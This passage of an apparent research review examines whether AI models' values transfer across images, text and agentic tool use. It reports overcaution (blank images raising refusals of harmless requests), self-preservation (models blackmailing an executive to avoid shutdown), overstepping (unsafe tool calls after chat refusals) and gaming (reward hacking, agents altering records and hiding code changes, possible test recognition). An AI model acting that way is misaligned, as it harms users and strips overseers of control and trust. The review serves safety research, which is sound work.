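To rule out misreading, Yang and colleagues compared each model's copy of the printed words with the original. They report a similarity above 95% for all models. That is true in the experiment on numbers, but in the trolley experiment the similarity was only 84% for LLaMA and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, partly because refusals to copy the text counted as failures. Even a perfect copy shows only that a model can read the words when asked to. Vision-language models often fail to use information they have encoded, so LLaMA could copy "six humans" correctly and still give the number little weight when it answered.

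Reading a question from an image can itself make it harder for models to understand. *Text2VLM* (2025) moved key words from ordinary questions into an image of text, with no scene, and found that open models understood the questions less well. Moral Dilemma Simulation did not test models on an image of the paragraph against a plain background. If models lost track of the numbers in such a test, the game scene could not be the cause.

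Even a blank image can change how a model behaves. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to typed requests that sound risky but are harmless. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose by 28 to 32 percentage points in three separate runs. Gemini-2.5-flash's hardly changed, from 16% to 13%. Filler text with as many tokens as the image did not have this effect on Qwen, so the length of the input was not the cause.

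Moral Dilemma Simulation also tested these three models. The two affected by a blank image were less sensitive to numbers when the dilemma was shown as a picture, while the third model's sensitivity stayed steady. Three models are too few to establish a link, and refusing a request differs from choosing whom to save. Still, part of the modality gap may come from receiving any image, whatever it shows. The direction of a blank image's effect also varies. With a blank image, the share of harmful requests that Pixtral-12B, another open model, carried out rose from 48% to 81%.

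In the caption condition, the model must describe the consequences and the moral conflict before it answers, which highlights the relevant facts and gives it something like a first draft of its reasoning. In the image condition, it must answer at once. The modality gap therefore reflects both the effect of seeing the picture and the loss of this written step. Researchers could separate the two by having the model write the same description and then answer with the picture still in view.

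Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that pictures bypass safety filters trained on text. As evidence, they say that Gemini's refusal rate was high in text and fell to nearly zero in images. But the rate was already low in text, at 1.06% in the second experiment and 0.55% on the trolley problem, and it fell to 0.51% and 0.06% in images. Gemini's choices also changed less than any other model's.

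The other explanation draws on dual-process theory in psychology, according to which people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like the first, but they did not measure anything in the models that corresponds to either process. The analogy also explains only half of the results. In the version of the theory they cite, intuition makes people recoil from harming someone, and deliberation leads them to weigh up the numbers. The loss of sensitivity to numbers fits a shift towards intuition, but such a shift should also have made the models less willing to use harm as a means, and they became more willing.

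All the pictures share one video-game style, so the results may not extend to photographs or other kinds of drawing. Other researchers have begun to use natural images. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses 2,566 image-text pairs from natural sources, each labelled by whether the wrongdoing appears mainly in the text or in the image. *MM-SCALE* (2026) records whether people based their judgement on the text, the image or both, and checks whether a model relied on the same source. A similar check in Moral Dilemma Simulation could help show whether a model had used the figures or just the printed words.

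### The android scenario as text and as a game

ABHBench includes the scenario in which an android must shoot another android to get information, and compares models' decisions in a text version with their decisions in the video game. Li and colleagues found a significant difference for nine of 12 models, all of which shot less often in the game. GPT-4.1 mini's shooting rate fell from 100% to 0%, and o3's from 87.3% to 0%. The other three models shot at most 3.4% of the time in text, so their rates could hardly fall.

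Besides pictures, the game version includes dialogue, named characters and the model's own notes on earlier events. To separate the effects of some of these, Li and colleagues added dialogue and screenshots to the text version one at a time for seven of the models. For five of those seven, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose to shoot.

| Model | Text | With images | With dialogue | With both | Game |
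|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.3 | 40.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1 | 13.6 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 19.9 | 53.1 | 16.9 |

In the images column, the dilemma stays in ordinary text, so the model does not have to read it from a picture. Moral Dilemma Simulation does not include this case. Shooting still fell, and it fell sharply for GLM-4.5V and o3. But dialogue alone also reduced shooting in every model, and for Gemma it did so much more than images did. So changing the story's content can have the same effect as changing the medium, and the new content may even justify the new choice.

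The effect of images also depended on their layout. Li and colleagues normally combined 16 screenshots into one grid, which made Gemma shoot less often than it did in text. When they gave it the same 16 screenshots as separate, full-size images, without dialogue, it shot 64.4% of the time, more often than in text. With only the latest screenshot, it shot 3.4% of the time. Some of these differences may come from the higher resolution or from what each layout leaves out, but they make it hard to identify a single effect of pictures on Gemma's choice.

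Pictures made several models in Moral Dilemma Simulation more accepting of harm as a means, but the game in ABHBench made most models less willing to shoot. The game shows characters with a history, while Moral Dilemma Simulation shows small figures beside a paragraph, so the content of a picture may matter more than the use of one.

### People in virtual reality

People also choose differently when they see a dilemma on a screen than when they read it. In 2014, the psychologist Indrajeet Patil and colleagues gave the same people dilemmas as text and in desktop virtual reality. Many sacrificed one person to save more in virtual reality after rejecting that choice in text, although the difference depended on which version came first. The virtual dilemmas also produced stronger physical signs of emotion. Kathryn Francis and colleagues found a similar shift in 2016.

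In these experiments, people judged an action in text but had to perform it in virtual reality, so the task changed as well as the medium. That makes the experiments closer to ABHBench's full game than to its added screenshots. They also count against a simple version of the intuition analogy, because people became more willing to sacrifice someone when the dilemma was more emotional. A model that changes its choice when a dilemma is shown as a picture is not necessarily less consistent than a person, but nobody seems to have tested people and models on the same dilemmas in both media.

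Time pressure complicates comparisons with games. Li and colleagues cite one experiment in which people helped virtual strangers less often under time pressure. They also cite a study of their source game, which found that players made the morally sound choice more often when they faced a countdown. Models in ABHBench faced no countdown, because the benchmark pauses the game while they respond.

### How an image shifts the representation of harm

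An image may change a model's choices by altering how the model represents the harm in a request. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied this in two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They presented each request once with an image and once with a caption in place of the image, to keep the content similar. They then trained a linear probe on each model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

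A probe trained on the text versions was about 90% accurate on new text, but only about 60% accurate on the versions with images. It classified about 95% of the harmless requests as harmless, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. To measure the shift behind these errors, Zou and colleagues defined two directions in the activity:

*s* = mean(harmless text) − mean(harmful text)

*m* = mean(harmful requests with images) − mean(the same requests as text)

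If *m* points in a similar direction to *s*, adding images moves harmful requests towards the region for harmless text. The more closely the two directions matched, the more often the models complied with those requests. Removing the part of the shift along *s* made the models safer on standard tests, which suggests that the shift contributed to the models' compliance.

However, a new probe trained on the image versions reached only about 65%. If images had moved all requests by the same amount, a new probe should have easily separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The images seem to have blurred that distinction as well as moving the requests, so a better readout, like the one that helped VGG-16 with drawings, might not have been enough.

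A related problem is that newer models can represent harm less clearly in one task than in another, even when both involve an image. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about an image with matched requests to locate something in it. The models represented the location requests as closer to harmless inputs. Fine-tuning moved these requests towards the region associated with refusal. On the study's scale, Qwen3-VL's average position for harmful location requests rose from 0.23 to 0.56, while the average for harmless ones rose only from 0.15 to 0.25.

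### Whether safety training in text carries over to images

Developers have often used only text to teach models to refuse harmful requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the neurons behind refusal in ten vision-language models, including both Qwen3-VL models from Moral Dilemma Simulation. The models refused fewer harmful text requests when these neurons were set to their average activity on harmless requests. Each model had 48 to 130 of these neurons, about 0.01% of the total.

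Disabling these neurons reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. A more revealing test paired a harmful picture with a neutral request for the steps of the activity shown, so only the picture conveyed the harm. The models refused about 65% of these requests on average, and disabling the neurons lowered this by about 20 points. So the neurons found using text contribute to refusals of harmful pictures, but most of those refusals remained when the neurons were disabled. The same search using pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new images.

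This is good evidence that refusal uses partly shared components, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on text. Some of the models may also have had safety training with images, which could explain the refusals that remained.

Experiments that control the training give more direct evidence. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) used *unlearning*, which trains a model to stop producing certain content. Unlearning on text alone, training only the language model and freezing the other components, greatly reduced harmful answers to inputs with images. Adding images to the training data helped very little, and the range of harms covered mattered much more. But *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) found that unlearning carried over incompletely in both directions, though more strongly from text to images than from images to text. It describes the resulting safety as often shallow.

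All these experiments concern refusing or avoiding harmful content. A model could learn to refuse dangerous requests in any medium and still weigh six lives against three differently in a picture than in text. To test that, researchers would have to train a model on text to resolve such conflicts in a particular way, then show it new conflicts as pictures.

Another approach is to teach moral similarity across media directly. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, start from the view that CLIP matches pictures and captions by their subject and was not designed to capture their moral content. They label images and texts with the five moral foundations, marking each as a virtue or a vice where it applies, and add a second training objective:

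total loss = (1 − λ) × CLIP loss + λ × moral loss

The moral loss penalises the model when the similarity between an image and a text differs from the overlap between their labels. The weight λ sets how much this counts. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of labels, their moral similarity is 2|*A* ∩ *B*|/|*A* ∪ *B*| − 1, which is 1 for identical sets and −1 for sets with no labels in common. A photograph of the purse theft and a sentence about a rigged election might both be labelled as cheating. Training would then draw them closer together, although they depict different things. Condez and colleagues report that the moral loss improved recognition of moral content in both images and text. However, an automatic classifier labelled most of the 15,000 training images. Learning to group examples of cheating also does not teach a model to choose against it.

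## Training that carries values into unfamiliar settings

A model that talks with people can also work as an *agent*, carrying out tasks by itself with software tools. The developer gives it a list of functions, such as one that sends an email or transfers money, and the model uses them by writing commands in a fixed format. In the purse example, a chat assistant can refuse to tell the man how to unlock the phone. An agent in a repair shop might receive the same request together with a tool that unlocks phones, and would have to refrain from using the tool. The situation is the same, but its presentation and the form of the response have changed. This matters because developers have done much of their safety training in conversation, and many companies now use the resulting models as agents.

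### Refusing in words and refusing to act

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three. Each set presented a request as ordinary chat, then with tools, then with tools and some pressure to comply. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for instance, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. The main measure is how often a model that refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe call for the same request once it had tools.

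| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat (%) | Of these, unsafe call with tools (%) | With a neutral system prompt (%) | With safety reminders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The second column of percentages averages over three kinds of system prompt, including one that encouraged tool use. Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

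The versions of a request differed in wording because the prompts with tools named the tool to use, so some of the failures may come from a request that spelled out the harmful step. But the pattern extends beyond small open models. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes six frontier models that attempted forbidden tool calls after refusing in text, even when the system prompt stressed safety. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that models that followed the rules in text broke them once they had tools.

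Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside their five models. They took the average activity for harmful chat requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and used the result as a "refusal direction". In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when the prompt included tools, much as adding an image moved harmful requests towards the region for harmless text. Weaker activity also predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no call rather than a safer one. So a weaker signal of harm explains part of the failure, and the rest must arise in how the models decide whether to act.

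### Why training in conversation left a gap

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email, learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and finds messages showing that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

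They considered three explanations. The rewards in Claude's safety training might have encouraged such conduct by accident, training in other skills might have generalised badly, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model behaved as it had learned to in pretraining. They now think the third is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data consisted of chat without tools. More reinforcement learning also reduced the misconduct, which would be odd if the rewards were causing it.

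On this account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. One result supporting this comes from a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The name doesn't change the harm or the available actions, so the trained values seem to have attached partly to a character called Claude. Even then they did not hold reliably, since the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

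### Demonstrations and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on data that closely resembled the tests. They had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal has a chance to pursue it unethically, and kept only responses in which the AI did not take the chance. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various versions of this data. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

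| Fine-tuning data | Size (million tokens) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, AI behaves well | about 30 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

About 10,000 examples of declining almost the same temptation had surprisingly little effect. To generate the better responses, the researchers added instructions such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave the final decision to humans. They removed these instructions before training. In one example, without the instructions, the AI declines to sabotage a rival and moves on. With them, it explains that the comparison between the two systems is unfair, that changing the data would still be falsification, and that it should object through proper channels.

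Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons for an action matter more than the action. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because the results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations. But the added instructions also changed what the AI did in the examples, for instance by making it raise objections openly. A model could have learned those habits without learning the reasons for them.

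The advice data is the best evidence that a value can survive a change of presentation. In these conversations, a person has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses an earlier accident, suggests ways to speed up approval, and declines to set the threshold for automated action. The AI has no tools and nothing at stake in these conversations. Yet 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of test-like data, in which the AI itself faced the temptation.

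How the responses were written mattered here too. As the last step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to follow its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training, so presenting the model with ethical dilemmas was not enough.

The advice data was also closer to the test than its format suggests. To create it, the researchers told Claude they were worried about a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles. The test changed the setting and who faced the temptation, but often kept the same conflict between a goal and the rules. It is therefore a fair test of value transfer as defined earlier, but weaker evidence that the model would do well in other kinds of conflict.

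Some evidence goes beyond these tests. The model trained on advice did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, where training on test-like data did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like data, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that data. A model can therefore score low for misconduct on a test that resembles its training data and still misbehave elsewhere.

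### Stories and unused tools

The researchers also tried changing what the model expects of AI characters. They trained it on documents that discuss the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, often with its reasoning narrated. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In one experiment, training on both the documents and the stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of training on constitutional documents remained after reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

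The final change was to the format of the safety training. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, left the user's message alone, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, yet models trained on a mixture that included these exercises improved faster on the agent tests. The researchers call the effect substantial in their introduction, but small though significant in their detailed results. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, it is hard to say how much the tools contributed. A gain from variety alone would fit the image experiments in which a larger pool of painting styles helped.

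Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaved in any of the original agent tests. But a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents altering records and hiding changes to code in other simulated workplaces.

### The same fine-tuning, different values

Li and colleagues, who introduced model spec midtraining, used their ambiguous chats about cheese to test whether documents can determine which value a model learns. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on the cheese chats. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

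The two values satisfy *V*₁(*d*, *A*) = *V*₂(*d*, *A*) in every cheese chat, so both give the same training error. Which value a model ends up with depends on what it had already learned and on how training changes it. The two Llama models were trained on the same demonstrations, so the difference between them must come from the documents.

There are two ways this could happen, however. The documents might have changed what the model learned from the cheese chats, or they might simply have made it more pro-American, whatever came next. Li and colleagues found that documents and chats together had a larger effect than documents alone. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, propose a stricter test. If *T* is the strength of the value, they calculate

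interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(chats only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

Suppose a model's pro-America score is 0.40 without the chats or the documents, 0.45 with only the chats, 0.60 with only the documents and 0.80 with both. The interaction is 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.15, so the combination adds more than the sum of the two separate effects. Baines and colleagues ran an approximate replication with six models and both values. Seven of the 12 interactions were positive, one of them only marginally, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had a clear interaction for America (0.16) but none for affordability. Documents can therefore shape what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations, though not reliably at this scale.

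### From documents to agents

Li and colleagues also applied the method to agents. Their documents discussed why a model should accept being replaced, why good ends do not justify harmful means, and why an AI should be cautious about its own judgement. The fine-tuning that followed used only single chat exchanges. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

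| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misconduct (%) | Qwen3-32B misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor safety chats | 68 | 54 |
| Safety chats with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then safety chats | 5 | 7 |

The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. Most of Qwen3's improvement came from chats with reasoning, and with enough of these chats it did about as well without the documents. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures, so the agent result is better supported than the cheese result.

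Li and colleagues tested whether explanations matter more than rules by comparing three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations did better against one error, in which a model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this error fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more rules. Developers can use both explanations and more detailed rules.

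McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, applied the method to Gemini 3 Flash and also found that the chat fine-tuning instilled traits that held up in unfamiliar situations. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that a model learned better from explained values than from rules or demonstrations, but improved only after more than about 2 million tokens.

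### When the effect of documents fades

OpenAI's midtraining experiment had a much less encouraging result. OpenAI trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems chose the better of two actions. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose the worse action, and the third on neither set. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions. It gave none of them safety training, so that it could isolate the effect of the documents.

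On the multiple-choice questions that the documents were based on, the models came out in the expected order. The gaps were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents. They mostly disappeared in chat tests of honesty, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's specification. The model that had read about good conduct and the model that had read about bad conduct did about equally well on all but two of these tests, and on one of those two the model that had read about bad conduct behaved better. Both did at least as well as the model that had read neither, so reading about the subject may have mattered more than which action the AI in the documents took. On the agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

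The documents originally came from a study by Cameron Tice and colleagues, which had found larger effects on the multiple-choice questions. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining*, the LessWrong post about that study, suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the questions resembled the documents, and OpenAI's results fit that suspicion.

Blackmail was the other exception among the chat tests. The model that had read about good conduct blackmailed less than the one that had read about bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents had a large benefit in this kind of test. So the two companies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, and part of the difference is that OpenAI tested a wider range of behaviour.

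### How easily later training changes the outcome

Baines and colleagues trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A model could follow a charter, which ranks crews by skill and fairness, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI clerks who follow the charter, and another on text about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 assignments chosen because the two rules gave the same answer, so these demonstrations did not show which rule to follow. When the rules later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

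The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with cases where the better answer was the one the documents opposed. The first model went from following the charter in 90% of its choices to 13%, and the second went from following profit in 92% to 46%. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

This is less fragile than it sounds, because the other 98% of the assignments fitted both rules equally well. Only those 164 demonstrations favoured one rule over the other, and they all favoured the same rule. A different experiment by the same researchers is more worrying. They repeated Li and colleagues' agent training for Qwen2.5 but reversed the response in a small share of the safety chats. With 2% reversed, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, although the other 98% still taught the intended conduct. The documents helped, since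 misconduct was 65% without them. But with 20% reversed, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as it would have with no safety training.

Documents were also a poor way to teach rules that the demonstrations left out. In one experiment, fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions. In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four rules made models less likely to use four others they had read about. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those other four fell from 74.6% to 49.6%.

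The effect also depended on the method of later training. In another Gemma model, training on text about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points when followed by fine-tuning on demonstrations, but by only eight when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then broke it by choosing the cheapest crew.

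Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between a model's statements and how it generalises. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. A known remedy is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, so that it does not learn to see itself as badly behaved. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect with about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

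The model came to speak well of hacking and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1, while models that had not read the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did lead models to adopt those views once they hacked. Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. That would help explain the cheese result, since a model has no strong existing associations with a taste for cream cheese.

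### Rewarding good conduct directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a different OpenAI experiment whose effects did generalise. They defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in 12 fields. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good response retracts the claim. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, and the model earned rewards in them for showing the relevant trait. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

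The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant. The model also deceived less when using tools, although none of the added data rewarded good conduct in tool use. Jagadeesh and colleagues note in their shorter account that the model had no earlier training on synthetic documents, so such training is not necessary for this kind of generalisation.

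In a harder test, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. When given programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, it avoided cheating 40.0% of the time, against 13.6% for the comparison model. Medical advice and programming have little in common on the surface, but honesty about what one does and does not know matters in both. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly suggest that apparently unrelated tests may depend on shared tendencies.

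A control experiment shows that the improvement came from rewarding the traits. It used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven of them. As with the advice data for Claude, exposure to difficult situations was not enough without a standard for responding well.

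Some of the gain came from the trained model refusing more often. It refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday chat, up from 1.5%. But when the researchers compared only cases where both models answered fully, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in several ways at once.

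| Study | How it taught values | What came afterwards | Result far from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents on Claude's constitution, and stories | General chat data, and in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens on a specification | Safety chats | Agent misconduct fell to 5% and 7% |
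| OpenAI | 340 million tokens about AIs choosing well | Reasoning training without safety data | No average change on agent tests |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for beneficial traits | None for the main tests | Better on 44 of 53 tests |

The amount of training text probably does not explain the difference in results, since OpenAI used far more than Li and colleagues and roughly as much as Anthropic's largest set of over 300 million tokens. The type of document is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic's documents describe one particular model's character and principles from many angles, while OpenAI's show fictional AI systems choosing between two options. Including reasons does not explain the difference, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the other option. Anthropic's stories about AI systems other than Claude also worked, so documents can have an effect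 without naming the model.

The training that followed the documents probably matters more. Li and colleagues found that documents alone had much less effect than documents followed by safety chats. If documents mainly determine which value a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations, they will do little when no such demonstrations follow, as in OpenAI's experiment. Long training on mathematics and code could also weaken whatever the documents taught. The result for Gemma under reinforcement learning fits both ideas. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with documents followed by mostly general chat data, so safety demonstrations are not always essential.

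The studies also used different models. OpenAI used one of its own reasoning models, Li and colleagues used open models with 32 billion parameters, and Anthropic used Claude models. Baines and colleagues found that the same documents and chats gave clearly different results in six small models, so the documents alone may not explain the disagreement. An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of the same model on each company's documents, with and without later safety training.

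Some of the apparent success may come from models recognising a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced the blackmail scenario, found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Training on hundreds of thousands of documents about AI systems facing temptation could make such scenarios easier to spot, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledge. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail test became public, so these models could not have known that test. They could still have noticed that the scenario looks contrived, since an executive's affair turns up just before a shutdown.

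Jagadeesh and colleagues have the best evidence against this explanation. Sixteen of their 53 tests used data from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on the real-conversation tests was 3.6 percentage points, well below the 9.1 for all tests. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or part of the larger gain may come from the model recognising artificial tests.

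A single course of training can strengthen one value and leave another almost unchanged. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an open model, gpt-oss-20b, that was trained on documents, then on demonstrations, and then with reinforcement learning based on a constitution. Before this training, the model refused harmful requests in plain language but answered 8.1% of them harmfully when they were rewritten as mathematics problems. Afterwards, that rate was at most 1.4%, so its refusals mostly held despite a large change in presentation. Its rate of lying about facts also fell after the documents and demonstrations, but returned almost to its original level after the reinforcement learning. It is hard to guess in advance whether training on one value will strengthen or weaken another, and Liu and colleagues have tried to predict this from models' internal activity.

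## Whether concept transfer predicts value transfer

Testing what a model recognises is much easier than testing how it will act. If every model that recognised a theft in a cartoon also treated it as a theft, developers could check a value in an unfamiliar presentation just by asking the model what it saw. The argument for relying on recognition in this way has three premises:

- *Dependence:* A model can apply a value to a case only if it recognises the case.
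- *Recognition:* Models still recognise a case when its style changes.
- *Attachment:* Training attaches the response to the concept and not to the concept's usual presentation.

Recognition and Attachment are enough to conclude that the value carries over to the new style. Dependence supports the reverse inference, that a value will fail wherever recognition fails.

### What recognition has to include

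It seems obvious that moral judgement depends on recognition, but recognising the purse theft might mean seeing that a man is taking an injured woman's purse, or it might mean seeing that he is doing wrong. Recognition in the second sense already includes the moral judgement, and tests with sketches of lions and banjos are no evidence that models have it. The argument is useful to developers only in the first sense, where they can test recognition separately from judgement.

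A model can also give the right answer without recognising the relevant concept. An assistant that refuses every request about unlocking phones will correctly refuse a thief, whether or not it recognises the theft. *MM-SCALE* warns that a model may reach a plausible verdict while ignoring relevant parts of an image or relying on details that are not there. These cases don't refute Dependence, because the model has not applied a value to the case. But they make a correct verdict weak evidence of recognition, so a good test has to check each step separately.

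*MM-MoralBench* (2024) partly does this. It starts from 116 moral violations and uses GPT-4o to write ten versions of each, with the same core event but different characters and places. The benchmark presents each version as a generated picture with a line of dialogue. In separate tasks, a model must judge the violation, classify it and respond to it. The benchmark varies the characters and places but does not redraw the same scene in another style.

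The evidence for Recognition is mixed. CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when trained without them, but the training data of the largest current models very probably includes most common styles. These models should therefore usually recognise a theft in a clear drawing, though perhaps not in a five-line sketch. When a model fails on drawings, the fault may lie in its late layers, as in VGG-16, while earlier layers still hold the information. Recognition is less of a problem in text, since a model presumably still knows what happened when a dilemma is told in the third person instead of the first. So for many changes of presentation, the argument depends mainly on Attachment.

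### The case from natural abstractions

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* offers the best general reason to expect both Recognition and Attachment to hold. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, an engineer needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. The exact positions of the atoms don't matter further away because noise drowns out their effects. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

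- *Abstractability:* For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system.
- *Human-compatibility:* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence:* A wide variety of cognitive systems, including artificial ones, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

If this is right, a model that learns to predict the world should end up with roughly the human concept of a dog, because that concept helps predict many more things than one limited to how fur looks in photographs. The hypothesis would also make it less surprising that drawings are recognisable at all, since an artist who leaves out most of a dog's detail tends to keep what matters to a viewer.

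In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth extends the idea to human values. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could easily point to the part that represents those values. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest. Yet neural networks often represent "tree" simply, with one neuron or one direction in their activity. Wentworth suggests that human values could have a similarly simple representation, because people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

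This would help with Attachment. Training feedback is never a perfect measure of what people value. But if a model already has a simple representation of human values, using it may be the easiest way to do well on the feedback. The trained response would then depend on the concept itself and should appear wherever the model recognises the concept.

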